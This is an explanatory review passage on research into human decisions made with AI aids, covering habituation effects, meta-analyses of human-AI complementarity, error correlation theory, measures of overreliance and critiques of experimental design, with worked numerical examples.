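People can also grow careless or impatient with an aid as they use it. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 trials, of which only 51 examined whether the effect of an aid changed with repeated exposure. The paper also defines several effects that a trial should separate.

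| Doctors | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Never had the aid, working alone | 70% |
| Using the aid for the first time | 78% |
| Using the aid after six months with it | 74% |
| Working alone after six months with it | 67% |

The immediate effect is a gain of 8 points. The habituation effect, from getting used to the aid, is a loss of 4. The total effect is their sum, a gain of 4 points, half of what a one-day trial would measure. The skilling effect, the change in what doctors can do without the aid, is a loss of 3 points here. Wang and Baiocchi describe the evidence on whether AI erodes people's skills as still at an early stage.

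Some trials randomly decide, case by case, whether a doctor sees the aid. A doctor who sees it on half of her cases gets half the exposure she would have in normal use, so any habit develops less fully. Wang and Baiocchi derive the resulting error for three simple patterns of behaviour in yes-or-no decisions. The table applies their formulas to a long trial of a model that is right 80% of the time.

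| What happens with full exposure | True change in accuracy | Change the trial picks up |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors agree 20 points more often, whether the model is right or wrong | +12 points | +6 points |
| Doctors tire of its mistakes and agree 4 points less often | −2.4 points | −1.2 points |
| Doctors agree 20 points more often when it is right and 20 points less often when it is wrong | +20 points | +10 points |

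The first row shows growing automation bias, which raises average accuracy only because the model is usually right.

To measure these effects separately, Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial in which some decision-makers always have the aid, some never have it, and the others start or stop using it at different times. This design needs many decision-makers. In their simulations of growing automation bias, it estimated the total effect more accurately than case-by-case randomisation only with at least about 175 of them when the bias was strong, and about 830 when it was half as strong. The median trial in their review had 89 decision-makers.

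## Whether person and model together beat either alone

Most trials of decision aids compare people who have the aid with people who don't. This shows whether the aid helps its users. To find out whether people with the aid also outperform the model, researchers have to test the model by itself.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) gives an example from experiments by Cabrera and colleagues. People in these experiments did several tasks with the same set-up, including judging whether hotel reviews were fake and classifying photographs of birds.

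| Task | People alone | Model alone | People with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The model made people more accurate on both the bird task and the hotel-review task. On the bird task, people and the model together were also more accurate than either alone, a result called complementarity. On the hotel reviews, however, the model alone was 4 points more accurate than people using it.

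The relevant comparison depends on the available alternatives. If the law requires a judge to make a decision, the comparison is between the judge with the model and the judge without it. A hospital that could let a model read some X-rays by itself should also check whether adding a doctor improves on the model alone. A doctor who slightly lowers average accuracy might still be worth including if she catches rare but seriously harmful mistakes.

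### The average across experiments

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026) presents a meta-analysis that AI agents carry out and update as new experiments appear. It covers 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI, such as language models. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. In those, people with AI did worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better (g = −0.35).

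Hedges' g, a standardised difference like those in Haag's meta-analysis, is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a slight correction for small samples. If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the two results mean that a person and an AI together score about 5 points higher than people alone, and about 3.5 points lower than the better of the two alone. Adding these figures would not give the AI's lead over people, because the first covers 451 experiments and the second only 54.

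The 2024 meta-analysis, which the researchers did by hand, found a similar pattern in 370 results from 106 experiments. People working with a model outperformed people alone by 0.64 but fell short of the better of the two alone by 0.23. Both figures come from the same experiments, since every experiment tested people alone, the model alone and the combination.

The two analyses cover different kinds of AI. The 2026 analysis leaves out simple predictive models and simulated AIs, and includes tasks such as writing. The 2024 analysis is closer to the case of a doctor reading a model's diagnosis, because 336 of its 370 results come from tasks in which people chose among options or gave a number. A supplement to the preprint, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), breaks down the results.

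| Results in the 2024 analysis | Number | Against people alone | Against the better party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tasks | 336 | +0.65 | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks, such as writing | 34 | +0.52 | +0.19 |
| Model better alone | 249 | +0.73 | −0.53 |
| People better alone | 121 | +0.39 | +0.39 |
| Explanation shown | 142 | +0.62 | −0.25 |
| No explanation | 228 | +0.65 | −0.21 |
| Confidence shown | 101 | +0.59 | −0.12 |
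| No confidence shown | 269 | +0.66 | −0.29 |

Results differed most, by far, according to whether the person or the model was better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the model at a task are also better at deciding when to trust it. A simpler reason is that people made the final decision in over 95% of the systems, so they could always keep their own answer. To match a better model, however, they would have had to follow it nearly every time.

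Explanations and confidence scores made no significant difference to either comparison. In the 2026 analysis, AI assistance improved people's performance more when it included an explanation (p = 0.002). This is weak evidence that the explanations helped, because experiments with explanations may differ from the others in many ways, and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. Haag's meta-analysis, which compared people with and without explanations more directly, found almost no benefit.

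### How an automated review can go wrong

In the 2026 analysis, AI agents found 15,495 records by searching databases and following citations. They rejected 13,092 after reading the titles and abstracts, and kept 420 papers after looking for the full text of the rest. An agent then extracted the averages, standard deviations and group sizes.

A mistake at any of these steps can change the result. For example, papers often report a standard error, which measures uncertainty about an average, instead of a standard deviation. In a group of 25 people, the standard error is a fifth of the standard deviation, so an agent that confused the two would calculate a g five times too large. An agent could also mistake one experimental group for another or miss an eligible paper.

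The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and so did an AI model from a different company. That model agreed with 90% of the decisions about abstracts and 83% of those about full papers. It found no wrong averages, standard deviations or group sizes, but finding no errors in 30 papers is still consistent with errors in up to about 10% of papers. Vaccaro and colleagues also warn that different AI models can make the same mistakes.

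Missed papers are harder to detect. If the agents wrongly rejected 2% of the 13,092 records, they missed about 260 eligible papers, and a random check of 30 rejections would probably find none of them. The missing papers would bias the average only if their results differed from those of the included papers.

Smaller experiments reported larger gains for person and model together over people alone, which could mean that small experiments with disappointing results remain unpublished. The comparison with the better of the two alone did not show this pattern clearly, but a few unusual experiments influenced it. Removing 8 of the 54 experiments reduces the combination's loss from 0.35 to 0.20.

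### Why the variation matters more than the average

The average loss of 0.23 in the 2024 analysis has a 95% confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.39. That interval describes uncertainty about the average, not how much the effects vary. The researchers estimated that the true effects had a standard deviation of about 1.1. If these effects are normally distributed, 95% of them lie between about −2.4 and +1.9, and around 42% are positive.

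Of the 315 results that measured accuracy on decision tasks, 44% showed people and model together doing better than either alone. A hospital therefore learns little from the average result about how its own doctors will do with its own model. It would learn more from finding out which of the two is more accurate and whether they make mistakes on the same patients.

The standard is also slightly too strict, because it compares the combination with whichever scored higher in the experiment, the person or the model. Even if the two are equally good, one will usually score higher by luck, and the combination has to beat a score raised by that luck.

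### Errors that differ, and a way to tell who is right

Suppose a model and two doctors each classify the same ten photographs as melanoma or mole, and each gets eight right. The first doctor misclassifies the same two photographs as the model, and the second misclassifies two others.

| Photographs | Model | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Right | Right | Wrong |
| 3–8 | Right | Right | Right |
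| 9–10 | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Right alone | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Most possible with the model | – | 8 | 10 |

The first doctor gains nothing from the model because it always gives the same answer she does, so she never has a reason to look again. The second doctor disagrees with the model on four photographs, and could get all ten right if she always knew whether to trust her own answer or the model's. If she tossed a coin on those four, she would get two of them right on average, for a total of eight, as before.

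For yes-or-no decisions, the accuracy of the pair is:

combined accuracy = share both get right + share they disagree on × chance of choosing the right side

A more accurate model makes complementarity harder to reach. If a model is right on 90% of cases, a doctor is right on 80%, and their errors are independent, they disagree on 26 of every 100 cases, and the model is right in 18 of those 26, or 69%. To improve on the model, the doctor has to choose correctly in more than 69% of the disagreements, and a vague sense of when to trust the model may not be enough.

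Software can sometimes choose which cases go to the model and which go to people. In an experiment by Hemmer and colleagues (2023), described by Vaccaro and colleagues, a model learned to classify images and to estimate how people would classify them. It classified the images for which its confidence was higher than its estimate of a person's confidence, and sent the rest to people. Together they were right 84% of the time, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the model alone. The 2026 analysis also found better results when people and AI divided the work, although it compared different experiments.

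### How far shared errors limit the gain

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, try to calculate how different the person's and the model's errors have to be. They measure the correlation between these errors, which is 0 if the mistakes are unrelated and 1 if both fail on exactly the same cases. Their main result is that some rule for combining the two answers and confidence scores beats the better of the two if and only if the correlation is below a threshold.

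The result assumes yes-or-no decisions and evidence that follows bell curves of equal width. It covers only rules that use answers and confidence scores, so a doctor and a model could still gain by discussing a case and reaching a new answer. The simple formula for the threshold applies only when both parties are about equally accurate and not much better than chance. The threshold is then close to their accuracy, so two parties who are each right about half the time would need a correlation below about 0.5 to do better together than alone.

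The paper nevertheless applies this to parties who are right 80% of the time, giving a threshold of 0.8. For two equally accurate parties, its fuller formula is accuracy² ÷ (1 − accuracy), which exceeds 1 once accuracy passes about 62%. A correlation can't be higher than 1, so the formula sets no limit above that accuracy.

A strict cut-off is also doubtful for equally accurate parties. As long as they sometimes disagree, any signal better than a coin toss should help. In the usual version of the bell-curve model, where the two parties' evidence has a correlation of r, the best combination separates "yes" cases from "no" cases better than either party alone by a factor of:

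√(2 ÷ (1 + r))

If the person and the model are each right 80% of the time and the two answers are equally common, the best combination is right 88% of the time when r is 0, 83% when it is 0.5 and 81% when it is 0.8. The gain shrinks as r rises and disappears only when r reaches 1.

Data in the same paper fit this weaker conclusion. Guo and colleagues combined people's and models' labels for images in 4,000 pairings. The average gain was 4.2 points for pairs below the paper's threshold and 0.3 for the others. They combined the labels with a formula, so the figures show what was possible rather than what users would achieve. They also report that only 30% of combinations in the 2024 meta-analysis did better than either alone, which doesn't match the figure of 44% for accuracy results on decision tasks.

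### What happened when doctors and models disagreed

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, make no assumptions about confidence or bell curves. They consider yes-or-no decisions in which the person never abandons an answer that the model shares. Two subtractions then give the result:

gain over the model = times the person was right to overrule it − times she was wrong to

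gain over the person = times she was right to switch to the model's answer − times she was wrong to

Complementarity occurs exactly when both are positive. This condition follows from counting the cases, so it can't be used to predict whether a new aid will work, but it is useful for finding out why an existing one doesn't.

The researchers applied the conditions to seven sets of medical data. In each, doctors gave a diagnosis, saw a model's diagnosis and then made a final decision. Five of the seven used simulated models.

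| Task | Doctors alone | Model alone | Doctors with model | Right to overrule | Wrong to overrule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Gut bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
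| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |

Doctors and model together did better than either alone in the last three datasets. These were also the only three in which the doctors on their own were at least as accurate as the model. This matches the pattern in the 2024 meta-analysis.

Campagner and colleagues attribute the four failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong model discourages people from correcting it. But their counts suggest that the doctors overruled the model too often. In those four datasets, the doctors kept their answer in 86% of the 1,188 cases where they were right and the model was wrong, but switched in only 34% of the 2,016 cases where they were wrong and the model was right.

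The doctors who assessed colitis also accepted only about 34% of the model's corrections. Their reluctance to switch hurt their accuracy less because they were right in 55% of their disagreements with the model.

The doctors' small improvement may not all have come from the model. They got 70 more cases right than on their first attempt. In 52 cases, they changed to the right answer when both their first answer and the model's had been wrong, and in 15 they abandoned a right answer that matched the model's. The net gain of 37 is more than half of the improvement, and a second look could have produced it without any advice.

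### Comparing users with an ideal user

Participants in an experiment can achieve complementarity and still miss most of the possible gain. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* measures the missed gain by comparing real users with an ideal one. The ideal user sees the case, her own first answer and the model's. She knows how often each answer is right in cases that look like this one, but not which is right this time, so she picks the one more likely to be correct.

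Suppose a group of doctors and a model each classify 200 photographs as melanoma or mole. They agree on 100 and are right on 90 of those. Of the 100 on which they disagree, 60 are sharp and 40 are blurred. The model is right on 48 of the sharp ones but only 8 of the blurred ones. The doctors would get the most right by following the model on the sharp photographs and keeping their own answers on the blurred ones.

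The real doctors follow the model on 50 of the 60 sharp photographs and 20 of the 40 blurred ones, choosing at random within each kind. They follow it in 70 disagreements, 10 more than the ideal user does. To separate the effect of following too often from that of following on the wrong photographs, the method adds a second ideal user, who must also follow the model 70 times but can choose on which photographs. She follows it on all 60 sharp photographs and 10 of the blurred ones.

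| Who decides | Right out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 134 |
| Model alone | 146 |
| Doctors with the model | 152 |
| Ideal user who must follow the model 70 times | 164 |
| Ideal user | 170 |

The most that anyone could gain over the model alone is 170 − 146 = 24 photographs. The doctors gained 6 (152 − 146). They lost 6 (170 − 164) by following the model too often overall, which is the reliance loss. They lost the remaining 12 (164 − 152) by failing to tell good advice from bad, which is the discrimination loss. The reliance loss is 25% of the possible gain, and the discrimination loss is 50%.

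This helps in deciding what to fix. A general warning to trust the model less could recover the right answer on at most 6 photographs here, while teaching the doctors that the model is poor at blurred photographs could recover more. The method is also fairer than a simple count of overreliance. If a doctor follows the model on a sharp photograph and it is wrong, the simple count records overreliance, even though following the model was the best choice available to her.

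The researchers reanalysed three earlier experiments in this way. In one, people used a model to spot fake hotel reviews. The model was so much better than they were that even an ideal user would barely have improved on it, so no display could have produced much complementarity. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues with law school admission questions, people using the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but achieved only a small part of the possible gain. They relied on the AI slightly too much overall, but nearly all of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

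The size of that loss is uncertain because it depends on how much the ideal user is assumed to know. The main estimates assume that she learns the right choice separately for each combination of question and answers from the experiment's own results, which no real person could have done. The researchers reached similar conclusions when they made the ideal less demanding by grouping similar cases.

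### When there is no best answer to find

Researchers can say that participants made bad decisions only if they gave them enough information to make good ones. Suppose participants want to avoid delays when booking flights, and know that a model correctly labels 80% of delayed flights and 80% of punctual ones. If the model predicts a delay, the chance of one is 80% when half of all flights are late, but 31% when a tenth are. Participants can't work out whether to book unless they also know how common delays are.

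Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, examined 46 experiments on decisions with AI. Thirty-nine drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 of those gave participants enough information to identify the best answer in at least one condition. In 25 experiments, the experimenters judged answers by a different standard from the one that determined participants' pay. Fourteen paid everyone the same amount, so a participant might reasonably have decided to finish quickly.

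The model's stated accuracy often did not match its accuracy in the experiment. If people are told that a model is right 90% of the time, and the researchers then choose cases on which it is wrong half the time, following it is sensible at first. This should not be counted as overreliance, because people are acting on the information they were given.

### Long sessions, frequent mistakes and online workers

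Zhang, Tong and colleagues point out in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* that many experiments ask people to do 20 to 50 similar tasks in a row, though many real decisions aren't made that way. They had 47 people guess professions from 50 short biographies with a model's help. The model made exactly one mistake in every five biographies. Some people did all 50 in one session, and others did them in ten short sessions at least an hour apart.

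Among people who did all the biographies in one session, the fitted rate of accepting wrong answers rose from about 47% in the first five biographies to 60% in the last five, while the time they spent on each fell from about 24 seconds to 10. Tiredness could explain this, but shorter sessions did not clearly reduce overreliance. People may instead have come to trust the model more. The participants with ten sessions also complained about how many there were, so splitting up the work may not have made it less tiring.

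A long series of cases can also help if people can learn from it. Berger and colleagues looked at three experiments with data for each case and found that people increasingly followed a better AI only when they had informative signals about it.

In experiments, researchers often make the model wrong more frequently than it would be in use. This changes the average effect of an aid, and it may also change people's behaviour if they notice the mistakes and stop trusting the model. Reporting results separately for right and wrong advice solves the problem with the average, but not any change in behaviour.

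Many participants are online workers, who have less knowledge than a professional and less to lose from a mistake. They usually see the same information as the model, which removes one of the main reasons for involving a professional. In the 2026 meta-analysis, online workers gained less from AI than other participants did. In the 2024 meta-analysis, however, the average loss relative to the better of person or model alone was 0.23 for both experts and non-experts. In four of the seven medical datasets, doctors also failed to improve on the model, so participants' inexperience can't be the whole explanation.

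### The case for controlled experiments

There are good reasons for some of these artificial features. A doctor would have to read 200 cases to see about ten mistakes from a model that is wrong on 5% of them, but only 20 cases if the model is wrong on half. Experiments with realistic error rates would therefore need far more cases or participants to measure overreliance, and specialists' time is expensive.

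It is also reasonable to study complementarity using cases on which people and the model are about equally accurate, as Bansal and colleagues did. In the hotel-review experiment, the model was far better than people, so the lack of a joint gain is weak evidence about how well the display works.

Simple tasks with known answers also let researchers change one thing at a time. Li and Steyvers could vary how well an AI's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones while keeping its accuracy fixed, which would be very hard with a model in a hospital. Hullman and colleagues accept that even when participants can't identify the best answer, an experiment with random assignment can show that an aid caused people to give more right answers, although it can't show that the people without the aid were reasoning badly.
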